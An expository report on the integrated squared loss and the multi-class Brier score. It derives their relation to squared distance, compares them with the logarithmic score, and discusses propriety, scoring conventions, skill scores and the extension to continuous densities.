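# The integrated squared loss and the multi-class Brier score: definition, relation to squared distance, and comparison with the logarithmic score

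## Forecasts as probability distributions and how they are scored

The integrated squared loss is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast against the observed outcome with a single number. Meteorologists devised scoring rules to summarise the performance of probabilistic weather forecasts. Economists use them to elicit people's beliefs, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers use them to fit and compare models. When the outcome is one of finitely many classes, the integrated squared loss equals the multi-class Brier score minus 1. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced that score in 1950. The usual alternative is the logarithmic score. Under both rules, the forecast that matches the true probabilities scores best on average, but the rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better.

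### Probabilities and densities

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. With finitely many outcomes, this is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online forecasting course, give the example of a forecast for tomorrow's weather that assigns 20% to rain, 30% to snow and 50% to neither. A forecaster who answers only "neither" reports less than she knows. Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, make the same point with a fair die. The good forecast gives each face a probability of one sixth, and naming a single face leaves out what is known about the die.

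For a continuous quantity such as air pressure, no single value has a positive probability, so the forecaster states a density, a function whose integral over any range is the probability of that range. The density at a point is a probability per unit of the quantity rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1 and depends on the unit. For example, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over an interval 0.1 metres long has density 10 on that interval, since 10 times 0.1 is 1. In centimetres, the interval is 10 units long and the same forecast has density 0.1.

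Let p be the forecast, y the outcome, and q the distribution that y comes from. Then p(y) is the probability, or the density, that the forecast gave to the outcome, and p_j is the probability it gave to class j. The mathematics is the same whether q is the forecaster's own belief, as when asking what she has reason to state, or the process that generates the data, as when asking how good a model is. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, acknowledges that one may object philosophically to a "true" distribution but keeps the term for the properly calibrated forecast given the available observations.

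### Loss, score and propriety

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats a score as a reward, so higher is better. Most later work treats it as a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel, who also do so, remark that scoring rules "should be called loss functions" but that the name has stuck. From here on, this report treats the score as a loss, L(p, y), so lower is better, and reverses the sign of results stated for rewards.

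The loss on one occasion says little, because a good forecast can meet an unlikely outcome. What matters is the expected loss of p under q, the average of L(p, y) with each outcome weighted by its probability under q. For classes this is

E_q[L(p, Y)] = q_1 L(p, 1) + q_2 L(p, 2) + … + q_n L(p, n),

and for densities an integral replaces the sum. Nobody knows q in practice, so evaluators use the mean loss over many pairs of forecast and outcome in its place.

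A loss is proper if, for every q, no forecast has a lower expected loss under q than q itself. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. The excess loss of p is its expected loss minus that of q. It is never negative for a proper loss, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only at p = q. Lindgren notes that a proper score does not reward cheating, so forecasters cannot lower their expected loss by overstating or understating their uncertainty.

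A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose an evaluator grades a density only by the squared difference between its mean and the outcome. Lindgren shows that the expected loss is then the variance of q plus the squared difference between the means of q and the forecast. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecast with the right mean has zero excess loss even if its spread is badly wrong. The rule is therefore of limited use for grading whole distributions.

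According to Gneiting and Raftery, the term "proper" seems to come from Winkler and Murphy in 1968, and the idea goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy.

Multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change which forecast is best. The zero point of a loss is therefore arbitrary, and its values may be negative. Gressmann and colleagues point out that neither the logarithmic nor the integrated squared loss is non-negative in general, and that this hardly matters because forecasts are compared by the differences between their losses.

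### The logarithmic loss

The logarithmic loss is −ln p(y), the negative natural logarithm of the probability or density that the forecast gave to the outcome. In Zhang and Ding's example, a forecast of 30% for snow has a loss of about 1.20 if it snows. A forecast of 10% would have a loss of about 2.30, and a forecast of 0% would have an infinite loss. Good proposed the rule in 1952. Machine-learning researchers call it log loss or cross-entropy, and minimising it over a data set is the same as maximising the likelihood. Its excess loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected value under q of ln(q(Y)/p(Y)). This is zero when p and q coincide and positive otherwise, so the logarithmic loss is strictly proper.

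### Why the obvious rule fails

The linear loss, −p(y), is simpler, but it is not proper. It is equivalent to giving the forecaster p(y) points, so it rewards putting high probability on the outcome that occurs.

With three classes and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the honest forecast has expected loss −(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = −0.38. A forecaster who believes q but states (1, 0, 0) has expected loss −0.5, which is better. The same happens with any number of classes, because the expected loss is minus a weighted average of the q_j, with the p_j as weights, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Putting all the probability on the most likely class therefore always minimizes the expected loss. The honest forecast does equally well only when all outcomes with nonzero probability under q are equally likely, and in that case any other way of dividing the probability among those outcomes does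 equally well too.

With densities, the incentive to narrow the forecast has no limit. Gneiting and Raftery take a standard normal q and compare the honest forecast with a uniform density on the interval from −ε to ε. The uniform forecast has a lower expected loss whenever ε is below about 0.83, and its loss keeps falling as ε shrinks. The honest forecast has an expected loss of about −0.28, while that of the uniform forecast approaches about −0.40, the negative of the normal density's peak height, as ε goes to zero.

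The linear loss is improper even though the logarithmic loss, −ln p(y), also falls as p(y) rises and is strictly proper. *Prediction scores*, a tutorial for the R package inlabru, lists the bare density among the improper scores and adds that this "might come as a surprise". The two losses differ in how they reward moving probability from one class to another. Under the linear loss, adding probability to class j reduces the expected loss at rate q_j, however much is already there, so moving more probability to the favourite always helps. Under the logarithmic loss, the rate is q_j/p_j, which shrinks as p_j grows. Moving probability no longer helps once these ratios are equal across classes, and since p and q each sum to 1, that happens exactly when p = q.

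There is experimental evidence that people exploit this flaw. Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, paid 48 Princeton students to forecast, move by move, the choices of players in recorded rounds of a two-person game. A third of the students were paid by a linear rule, a third by a quadratic rule and a third by a logarithmic rule. The linear group's forecasts were closer to 0 and 1 than those of the other groups, as theory predicts, and were poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match the frequencies. Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, screened their subjects for linear utility so that attitudes to risk would not affect the result. They found that behaviour under an improper rule fits the theory when people forecast over many periods. Inexperienced subjects may miss the best strategy early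 on, so a short trial could make an improper rule look harmless.

Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000, each with five runs of a weather model and the pressure later observed. They turned each set of runs into a normal density centred on the mean of the five, with a standard deviation r times that of the runs, and searched for the r with the best average score. The runs were too close together. Their mean had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars, but their typical spread was 2.13, so a sensible r had to exceed 1 and would perhaps be near the ratio of the two, 1.55. The best r was 2.18 under the quadratic score, which is the integrated squared loss with its sign reversed, and 2.41 under the logarithmic score. Under the linear score it was 0.05, which gave a forecast with one-twentieth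 the spread of an already overconfident ensemble. The best r was 0.02 under a similar score, the probability that the forecast gives to the range within one millibar of the observation, which meteorologists had used to assess real ensembles.

Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, called linear scores "appealing in their simplicity in practice" and raised the question of how much propriety matters when choosing a measure. Propriety may not always matter much when the score only describes a fixed set of forecasts, but the pressure data suggest that it matters very much once anyone tunes a forecast to the score.

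The linear loss is not the only flawed score. Lindgren discusses an early attempt to improve on squared error by adding the forecast's variance as a penalty. The sum looks like the familiar "bias squared plus variance", but its expected value is lowest when the forecaster claims to have no uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery find that statisticians have used the same formula to choose between models.

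### The integrated squared loss and its names

The integrated squared loss keeps the reward for p(y), doubles it, and sets against it a charge for concentration:

classes: L(p, y) = p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n² − 2p(y)

densities: L(p, y) = ∫ p(x)² dx − 2p(y)

The first term is the squared norm of p, written ‖p‖², so both lines can be written as L(p, y) = ‖p‖² − 2p(y). This term does not depend on the outcome. For n classes, it is smallest, at 1/n, when all classes have equal probability, and it rises to 1 when one class has all the probability. Zhang and Ding describe it as a "quadratic punishment" that corrects the naive rule.

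The repair works because the penalty, the sum of the squared probabilities, rises faster as p_j grows. Adding a little probability to class j lowers the expected loss at the rate 2q_j through the p(y) term and raises the penalty at the rate 2p_j. If p_j is below q_j for one class and above it for another, moving probability from the second class to the first therefore lowers the expected loss overall. At p = q, no shift lowers it. The factor of 2 in front of p(y) puts the minimum there. Without it, a forecaster who believed (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would do best to state roughly (0.42, 0.32, 0.27), which is too close to uniform. With the factor included, the excess expected loss equals the squared distance between p and q.

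The expected losses of four forecasts when q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) show the three rules side by side.

| Forecast p | Linear | Logarithmic | Integrated squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), honest | −0.38 | 1.03 | −0.38 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.50 | infinite | 0.00 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.45 | 1.26 | −0.24 |
| (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) | −0.40 | 1.48 | −0.31 |

The honest forecast ranks last under the linear loss and first under the logarithmic and integrated squared losses. For the bottom two rows, the logarithmic loss ranks (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) above (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), while the integrated squared loss reverses that order. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data. Propriety determines which forecast is best but not the order of the rest, so choosing between two strictly proper losses requires some other argument.

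The integrated squared loss has several names. Gressmann and colleagues use this one and give two synonyms, "Gneiting loss" for densities and "multiclass Brier loss" for classes. The first synonym refers to Tilmann Gneiting, though Gneiting and Raftery write 2p(y) − ‖p‖², call it the quadratic score, and present it as the density counterpart of the score that Brier had proposed for classes. The documentation of skpro, the Python library that Gressmann and colleagues released alongside their framework, lists "continuous Brier loss", "Gneiting loss" and "(mean) squared error", with a warning that the last name is confusing. Mean squared error ordinarily compares a single predicted number with the outcome and involves no distribution.

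"Quadratic" is the most common label in recent theoretical work, but it does not show whether the score is a loss or a reward. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the formula as a loss and calls it the standard "quadratic (Brier)" rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses "quadratic score" for densities, also as a loss. Gneiting and Raftery define the quadratic score as a reward to be maximised. The quickest way to tell is the sign of the 2p(y) term, which is negative in a loss and positive in a reward.

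## The Brier score for several classes

### What Brier proposed

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted to stop forecasters from hedging, which means stating something other than what they expect because it will score better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) describes a forecaster who must either ignore the verification system or let it "do the forecasting for him" by hedging. Brier doubted that any score could prevent this for every kind of forecast, but he thought it was possible for forecasts stated as probabilities.

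His score compares each stated probability with what happened. Write K for the number of classes, and let e_j be 1 if class j occurred and 0 if it did not. On one occasion the score is

B(p, y) = (p_1 − e_1)² + (p_2 − e_2)² + … + (p_K − e_K)²,

and the score of a series of forecasts is the average over all occasions. It is 0 if the forecaster put all the probability on the class that occurred, and 2 if she put all of it on a class that did not.

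Brier's example is a set of ten forecasts of rain or no rain, in a period when it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts score 0.19. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart, and so gives the same forecast every time, does best by stating a 0.3 chance of rain, which scores 0.42. If he states certain dryness every time, he scores 0.60, because each of the three wet occasions scores 2 and the rest score 0. Brier also considered a forecaster who always states a 0.2 chance of rain, as long-run climate records might suggest. This scores 0.44, so recognising that the period is wetter than usual improves the score slightly, even without being able to pick out the wet occasions.

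The Bureau had already tried the score for several months on experimental six-hour precipitation forecasts. The score drew some criticism at first, which Brier attributed mostly to misunderstanding, or to forecasters' disappointment at how seldom they could predict rain with confidence. They had reason to be disappointed, because in a series of 85 forecasts, it rained after only about half of those that gave rain a probability of 0.8 or more.

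### From squared errors to the squared norm

Each term of Brier's sum expands to p_j² − 2p_j e_j + e_j². Added over the classes, the first parts give the squared norm ‖p‖². Since e_j is zero except for the class that occurred, the second parts leave only −2p(y) and the third leave 1. Therefore

B(p, y) = ‖p‖² − 2p(y) + 1 = L(p, y) + 1.

The extra 1 has no effect on any comparison.

Take p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Its squared norm is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

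| Class that occurs | p(y) | Integrated squared loss | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.74 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 2.30 |

Brier's original formula gives the same result. If class 1 occurs, the errors are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.26.

The squared norm is the same in every row, so the Brier scores differ only through −2p(y). The score rises by 0.60 from class 1 to class 2 and by 0.40 from class 2 to class 3. The logarithmic loss depends instead on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it rises more in the second step (1.10) than in the first (0.69).

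### Competing conventions

Published Brier scores follow several conventions, and many authors do not say which one they use. With two classes, such as "rain" and "no rain", the two errors are always the same size, so the sum counts the same squared error twice. Most writers on yes-or-no events count it once, using the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. This score runs from 0 to 1, and on that scale Brier's 0.19 becomes 0.095.

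By default, the *brier_score_loss* function in Python's scikit-learn library halves the sum for two classes but not for three or more. In the documentation's example, four yes-or-no forecasts score 0.0375 with the halving and 0.075 without. Adding a third class and giving it zero probability in every forecast therefore doubles the default score, although the forecasts are no worse.

With three or more classes, the Brier score has to include the squared errors on every class. The two-class form, (1 − p(y))², scores only the class that occurred, and it is not proper with more than two. For example, a forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would do best to state roughly (0.61, 0.35, 0.03), which is overconfident.

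Other authors divide the sum by the number of classes. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls this modern usage and explains that it brings the score into the range from 0 to 1. However, only two-class forecasts can reach 1. With K classes, the worst possible score is 2/K, or 0.02 for 100 classes, so even very poor forecasts will look good to a reader who expects the scale to end at 1.

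The sign varies too. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front of Brier's sum, so higher scores are better. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) also reverses the sign but drops the constant, which leaves 2p(y) − ‖p‖². The next table applies these conventions to the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when class 1 occurs, and to a uniform forecast, which gives each class probability 1/K.

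| Convention | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), class 1 occurs | Best and worst values | Uniform forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over classes | 0.26 | 0 and 2 | 1 − 1/K |
| Sum divided by K | 0.087 | 0 and 2/K | (1 − 1/K)/K |
| Minus the sum | −0.26 | 0 and −2 | −(1 − 1/K) |
| 2p(y) − ‖p‖² | 0.74 | 1 and −1 | 1/K |
| Integrated squared loss | −0.74 | −1 and 1 | −1/K |

### Why a raw score needs a baseline

The last column of the table follows from the formula. A uniform forecast has squared norm 1/K and assigns probability 1/K to whichever class occurs, so its Brier score is always 1/K − 2/K + 1 = 1 − 1/K. That is 0.5 for two classes, 0.67 for three, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. A score of 0.6 is therefore worse than that of a uniform forecast with two classes, but much better with ten. The logarithmic loss must also be interpreted relative to the number of classes, since a uniform forecast scores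 ln K. That baseline grows without limit as K increases, while the Brier baseline approaches 1.

Dividing the Brier score by the number of classes, K, can reverse a comparison between data sets. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, tabulates the average scores of seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of labelled pictures with 10 and 100 classes. Resin's formula is the plain sum, but the tabulated values fit it only if they were also divided by K. The table gives scores multiplied by 100, and a forecaster who always states the class frequencies scores 9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100, whereas the plain sum would give 90 and 99. As printed, the CIFAR-10 classifiers score 0.781 and look worse than the CIFAR-100 classifiers at 0.327, even though they pick the right class 95.1% of the time against 77.5%. Undoing both the division and the multiplication by 100 gives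 0.078 for CIFAR-10 and 0.327 for CIFAR-100, the order one would expect from their accuracy.

The uniform forecast is too easy to beat when some classes are much more common than others. Brier showed that the best constant forecast gives each class a probability equal to its frequency, and that its score is 1 minus the sum of the squared frequencies. For two classes with frequencies of 95% and 5%, this is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095. A model that scores 0.09 on such data is only slightly better than this constant forecast, although the same score would be excellent on two equally common classes.

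Even a good baseline does not make scores fully comparable across populations, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated patients with known risks and scored forecasts equal to those risks. On the 0-to-1 scale, these ideal forecasts had a median score of 0.167 when the risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.054 in a setting labelled "osteo prediction". Adding 0.1 to every forecast in the second setting raised the median only to 0.064. A biased model can therefore score far better than one that gives the exact risks, if the biased model's patients are easier to predict.

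Hoessly also warns against taking a score of 0 as a sign of a perfect model. When the true risks lie strictly between 0 and 1, even a forecaster who states them exactly cannot score 0, so a score of 0 on real patients suggests an error or overfitting. A model that scores close to the constant forecast is not necessarily useless, because the patients' true risks may be close together.

### Skill scores

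One way to deal with the differences in scale is to divide by the baseline. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) divides the Brier score by that of the best forecast that ignores the individual case, which cancels any halving or division by K. In Resin's table the result is about 0.09 for CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for CIFAR-100. Meteorologists usually subtract this ratio from 1 and call the result a skill score:

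skill = 1 − (score of the forecasts) / (score of the reference forecasts).

The skill is 1 for forecasts that put all the probability on what happened, 0 for forecasts as good as the reference, and negative for worse ones. Brier's ten forecasts have a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are "generally improper", even when the underlying score is proper. The problem arises because the denominator can depend on the outcome. Suppose the reference always gives rain a 20% chance, and the evaluator computes a separate skill score for each day. On the 0-to-1 scale, the reference scores 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. Dividing by these numbers makes a given squared error count 16 times as much on a dry day as on a wet one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% would then get the best expected skill score by stating 1/17,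 or about 6%.

Evaluators can avoid most of this by averaging first and dividing once. The meteorologist Allan Murphy compared the two methods in 1973 and found that the skill score for individual forecasts may encourage considerable hedging, while the one for a whole collection generally encourages only a modest amount. With 100 or more forecasts, the collective version is approximately strictly proper. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) explains that the skill score remains proper if the evaluator fixes the denominator in advance from other data, because the denominator is then a constant. A denominator computed from the outcomes under evaluation varies with those outcomes, though less as the sample grows. The impropriety therefore matters little for a large archive of forecasts but could matter for a short contest.

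Jolliffe and Stephenson's main result is that no proper score for yes-or-no events can give every constant forecast the same expected score if it is an average of separate scores for each forecast. One might want equal scores because no constant forecast shows any ability to tell occasions apart. In Brier's example, a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 and a constant forecast of 0.2 scores 0.44. The same forecasts can therefore have negative skill against one unskilled reference and positive skill against another. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring forecasts to beat the best unskilled forecast.

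Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, recommends reporting the plain difference between two systems' scores instead of a skill score, which uses their ratio. Skill scores are headline measures at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office, but a skill of 1 is often unattainable because it requires certainty about things that nobody can know in advance. The ratio is also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft shows this for the mean squared error of two equally good systems that predict single numbers, with independent, normally distributed errors. Their true relative skill is 0, but the expected skill score from N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for N = 10. He also finds biases in the skill-score form of the Brier score. The difference seems the better default. The reference's score does not depend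 on what the forecaster states, so subtracting it does not change the forecaster's incentives, and the constant 1 that separates the Brier score from the integrated squared loss cancels.

### The squared norm as a chance of coincidence

The squared norm is also the probability that two independent draws from p give the same class. Both draws give class j with probability p_j × p_j, and summing over the classes gives p_1² + … + p_K² = ‖p‖². For (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), this probability is 46%. It is high for a concentrated forecast and lowest for a uniform one.

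This makes it possible to estimate the loss without knowing the probabilities, as long as one can sample from the forecast. Let x1 and x2 be the two draws, and write 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The average value of 1[x1 = x2] is ‖p‖². Each of 1[x1 = y] and 1[x2 = y] has average value p(y), so together they supply the 2p(y) in the loss. Hence

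1[x1 = x2] − 1[x1 = y] − 1[x2 = y]

has average value ‖p‖² − 2p(y) = L(p, y). It is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average for any p and any y. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* gives it with the sign reversed, for models that generate text without revealing its probability.

The estimate can take only three values: −1 if at least one draw matches the outcome, 1 if both draws give the same wrong class, and 0 if they give different wrong classes. With p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and class 1 as the outcome, these cases have probabilities 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06. The expected value is −0.84 + 0.10 = −0.74, as in the table above. A single estimate is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 here, so it is useful only when averaged over many outcomes or many draws.

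With m draws from p, the share of pairs of different draws that land in the same class estimates ‖p‖², and the share of draws equal to y estimates p(y). Summing the squares of the observed class frequencies overestimates ‖p‖² by (1 − ‖p‖²)/m on average, because it counts each draw as matching itself. For two draws from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), this sum averages 0.73, while ‖p‖² is 0.46.

The logarithmic loss has no counterpart to this estimate, because no quantity computed from a fixed number of draws has an average of −ln p(y) for every p. The average of any such quantity is a polynomial in the class probabilities, and −ln p(y) is not a polynomial. The evaluator can get an unbiased estimate by drawing until the outcome turns up, but that takes 1/p(y) draws on average, which is a great many when the forecast gave the outcome a low probability.

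## The same loss for continuous densities

For densities, the integrated squared loss is L(p, y) = ∫ p(x)² dx − 2p(y). Most of the theory for classes also applies to densities, but the bounds of the Brier score do not. The density version also fails for some forecasts and some kinds of data.

Despite the name "Gneiting loss", the density version dates back to at least 1973. In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), Matheson and Winkler list a quadratic and a logarithmic rule for densities, and remark that such rules came from the discrete ones "by limiting arguments". They thought the density rules somewhat deficient because these rules ignore how much probability lies near the outcome, and they developed an alternative that became the continuous ranked probability score. The journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and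 Winkler, 1976), notes that work on scoring rules had mostly concerned discrete distributions. Winkler had earlier suggested a way to elicit a whole density with a discrete rule. The experimenter cuts the range into random intervals, keeps the cuts secret until the forecaster has stated her density, and then scores the probabilities that her density gives to the intervals.

### Why the outcome cannot be a density

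For classes, the Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and a list with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 elsewhere. The continuous counterpart of that list is a point mass, which puts all the probability on the single value y. A point mass has no density, but a narrow block can stand in for it. Let b be the uniform density on an interval of width h centred on y, which has height 1/h. Then

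∫ (p(x) − b(x))² dx = ‖p‖² − 2 × (average of p over the interval) + 1/h.

As h shrinks, the average tends to p(y) if p is continuous at y, so the part that depends on the forecast tends to L(p, y). The remaining term, 1/h, is the squared norm of the block and grows without limit. The squared distance from a density to a point mass is therefore infinite for every forecast, which makes it useless as a score.

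The term 1/h corresponds to the constant 1 in the Brier score. Dropping it leaves a finite loss, which can be negative. For example, if q is a standard normal density, the honest forecast has an expected loss of about −0.28.

### From narrow bins to a density

The same loss emerges from the class version when the classes are narrow bins. Divide the line into bins of equal width h. A bin around the point x has probability of about h p(x), so the class loss is

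Σ (h p(x_k))² − 2h p(y) = h [Σ h p(x_k)² − 2p(y)],

where x_k is the centre of bin k. The sum inside the brackets approximates the integral of p². Dividing the class loss by h therefore gives L(p, y) in the limit.

The next table shows this for a standard normal forecast and an outcome of y = 0, with one bin centred on 0. The density losses are −0.516 for the integrated squared loss and 0.919 for the logarithmic loss.

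| Bin width h | Class loss | Class loss divided by h | Brier score | Logarithmic loss of the bin | Logarithmic loss plus ln h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.495 | −0.495 | 0.505 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 0.1 | −0.0516 | −0.516 | 0.948 | 3.222 | 0.919 |
| 0.01 | −0.00516 | −0.516 | 0.995 | 5.524 | 0.919 |

The convergence is fast, and even bins one standard deviation wide come within about 4% of the density loss. The Brier score itself approaches 1 as the bins narrow. With h = 0.1, the best score this forecast can get is 0.948, when the outcome falls on the most likely value, and the score cannot exceed about 1.028 however far away the outcome falls. A reader used to a scale from 0 to 2 would take 0.948 for a bad score.

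The difference between two forecasts' Brier scores shrinks with the bin width h, so a score over fine bins needs many decimal places. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) also divides the class score by the number of classes, so on a fixed range the difference shrinks with the square of h. Under the logarithmic loss, the difference between two forecasts stays about the same at any small bin width, because the bin version of the loss exceeds the density version by −ln h for every forecast.

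When bins are unequal, the class loss gives errors in the density more weight where the bins are wider. Suppose a forecast density is too high by 0.1 throughout a range of length 1. If ten bins of width 0.1 cover the range, each bin probability is off by 0.01, and the squared errors add up to 0.001. If one bin covers it, the probability is off by 0.1 and the squared error is 0.01, ten times as large. The class loss is still strictly proper for the bin probabilities, but its ranking of imperfect forecasts depends on where the evaluator drew the boundaries.

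An evaluator who wants the density loss can divide each bin's contribution by that bin's own width. With P_k for the probability of bin k and h_k for its width, this gives

Σ P_k²/h_k − 2P_y/h_y,

where the subscript y marks the bin that contains the outcome. This is exactly the density loss of a histogram with those bin probabilities. The logarithmic loss needs no such correction for comparisons, since unequal widths only add −ln h_y, which depends on the outcome and not on the forecast.

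### Closed forms for common densities

The outcome term 2p(y) takes one evaluation of the density, but the squared norm takes an integral. For the most common families it has a simple formula. Squaring a normal density with mean m and standard deviation s gives

p(x)² = exp(−(x − m)²/s²) / (2πs²).

The exponential part has area s√π, so ‖p‖² = 1/(2s√π), or about 0.282/s. The loss is then

L(p, y) = 1/(2s√π) − (2/(s√(2π))) exp(−(y − m)²/(2s²)).

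For a normal density with standard deviation s, the loss is lowest, at about −0.516/s, when the outcome equals the mean. It crosses zero about 1.44 standard deviations from the mean and approaches about 0.282/s farther out. For a uniform density of width w, the squared norm is 1/w, so the loss is −1/w if the outcome falls inside the interval and +1/w if it falls outside.

| Forecast density | Squared norm | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
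|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation s | 0.282/s | −0.516/s | 0.282/s |
| Uniform, width w | 1/w | −1/w | 1/w |
| Exponential, mean t | 0.5/t | −1.5/t | 0.5/t |

In every row the highest loss equals the squared norm, because the loss is greatest where the density is zero or nearly zero. The forecaster therefore knows in advance the most she can lose. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit. For a standard normal forecast it is 0.9 at the centre, 13.4 at five standard deviations and 50.9 at ten, while the integrated squared loss is 0.282 at both five and ten standard deviations.

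The uniform formula also shows how the squared norm removes the linear loss's incentive to narrow a forecast. If a forecaster believes in a standard normal distribution but states a uniform density from −0.1 to 0.1, she believes the outcome has only about an 8% chance of falling in that interval. Her expected integrated squared loss is (1 − 2 × 0.08)/0.2, or about 4.2, compared with −0.28 for the honest forecast. The best uniform density centred on 0 is about 3.1 wide and has an expected loss of −0.24, which is still worse than the honest forecast's.

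### No bounds across forecasts

The highest and lowest losses in each row of the table depend on how narrow the forecaster makes the density. As s or w goes to zero, the lowest loss goes to minus infinity and the highest to plus infinity. The loss for densities is therefore unbounded, unlike the Brier score, which always lies between 0 and 2.

A uniform forecast of width 0.001 has a loss of −1,000 if the outcome falls inside its interval and +1,000 if it falls outside. In an archive of 1,000 forecasts, one such miss raises the mean loss by about 1, which is more than the 0.80 gap between the best and worst outcomes for a standard normal forecast. The common argument that the Brier score is robust because no single forecast can add much to the loss holds for classes, but it holds for densities only if something limits how narrow the forecasts can be.

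A cap on the density is enough to bound the loss. If p never exceeds M, then ‖p‖² = ∫ p(x)² dx ≤ M ∫ p(x) dx = M, so the loss stays between −2M and M. A histogram density with bins of width h never exceeds 1/h.

The logarithmic loss needs the opposite protection, against forecasts that give the outcome almost no density. The forecasting website Metaculus scores continuous questions by the logarithm of the density at the outcome and, according to its *Scores FAQ*, adds a uniform density of height 0.01 to every forecast to prevent extreme scores. The integrated squared loss doesn't need this floor, because a forecast with zero density at the outcome has a loss of only its squared norm, and a floor would not stop very narrow forecasts from dominating an average.

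### Densities with an infinite squared norm

Some legitimate densities have no finite squared norm. The standard example is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is

p(x) = 1/(π√(x(1 − x))).

The arcsine density, 1/(π√(x(1 − x))) on the interval from 0 to 1, is U-shaped and rises without limit at both ends. It might suit a proportion that tends to be close to 0 or 1. Its square is 1/(π²x(1 − x)), which behaves like 1/(π²x) near 0, so the integral of the square is infinite. The forecast therefore has infinite loss for every outcome strictly between 0 and 1, even if the outcome is drawn from exactly this density.

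A forecaster who believes this distribution would do better to state a uniform density, which always has a loss of −1. She would do better still to keep only the part of her distribution between 0.001 and 0.999 and rescale it to have area 1, which gives an expected loss of about −1.40. Cutting one millionth from each end instead gives about −2.80. Smaller cuts lower the expected loss without limit, so she has no best forecast, and stating the true density gives her the worst possible loss. Under the logarithmic loss, the true density has an expected loss of −0.24 and the uniform density has 0, so the honest forecast does better, as propriety requires.

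For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery claim strict propriety only relative to the square-integrable densities. Gressmann and colleagues also list square-integrability among the conditions one may place on the set of permitted distributions, and assume that the true distribution belongs to that set.

The restriction to square-integrable densities excludes little in practice. Every bounded density qualifies, including all normal and uniform densities and their finite mixtures. Some unbounded densities also qualify, such as Beta(0.6, 0.6), which rises without limit at 0 and 1 but has a squared norm of only about 1.63. A beta density is square-integrable exactly when both of its parameters exceed 1/2, so Beta(1/2, 1/2), at the boundary, does not qualify. Someone fitting beta densities by this loss should keep the parameters away from that boundary.

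### Outcomes that repeat an exact value

Data that repeat an exact value cause more trouble. Rainfall, for example, is exactly zero on every dry day, so its distribution has a point mass at zero and no density can describe it.

Forecasters can exploit a score that uses densities for such data. The simplest way is to change the density at a single point, which changes no probability. A forecaster could declare an enormous density at exactly zero, leave the squared norm unchanged, and be rewarded on every dry day. Gneiting and Raftery's definition prevents this by taking the density at a point to be the limit of its average over ever smaller surrounding regions. The forecaster then has to give the spike at zero some width, which adds to the squared norm.

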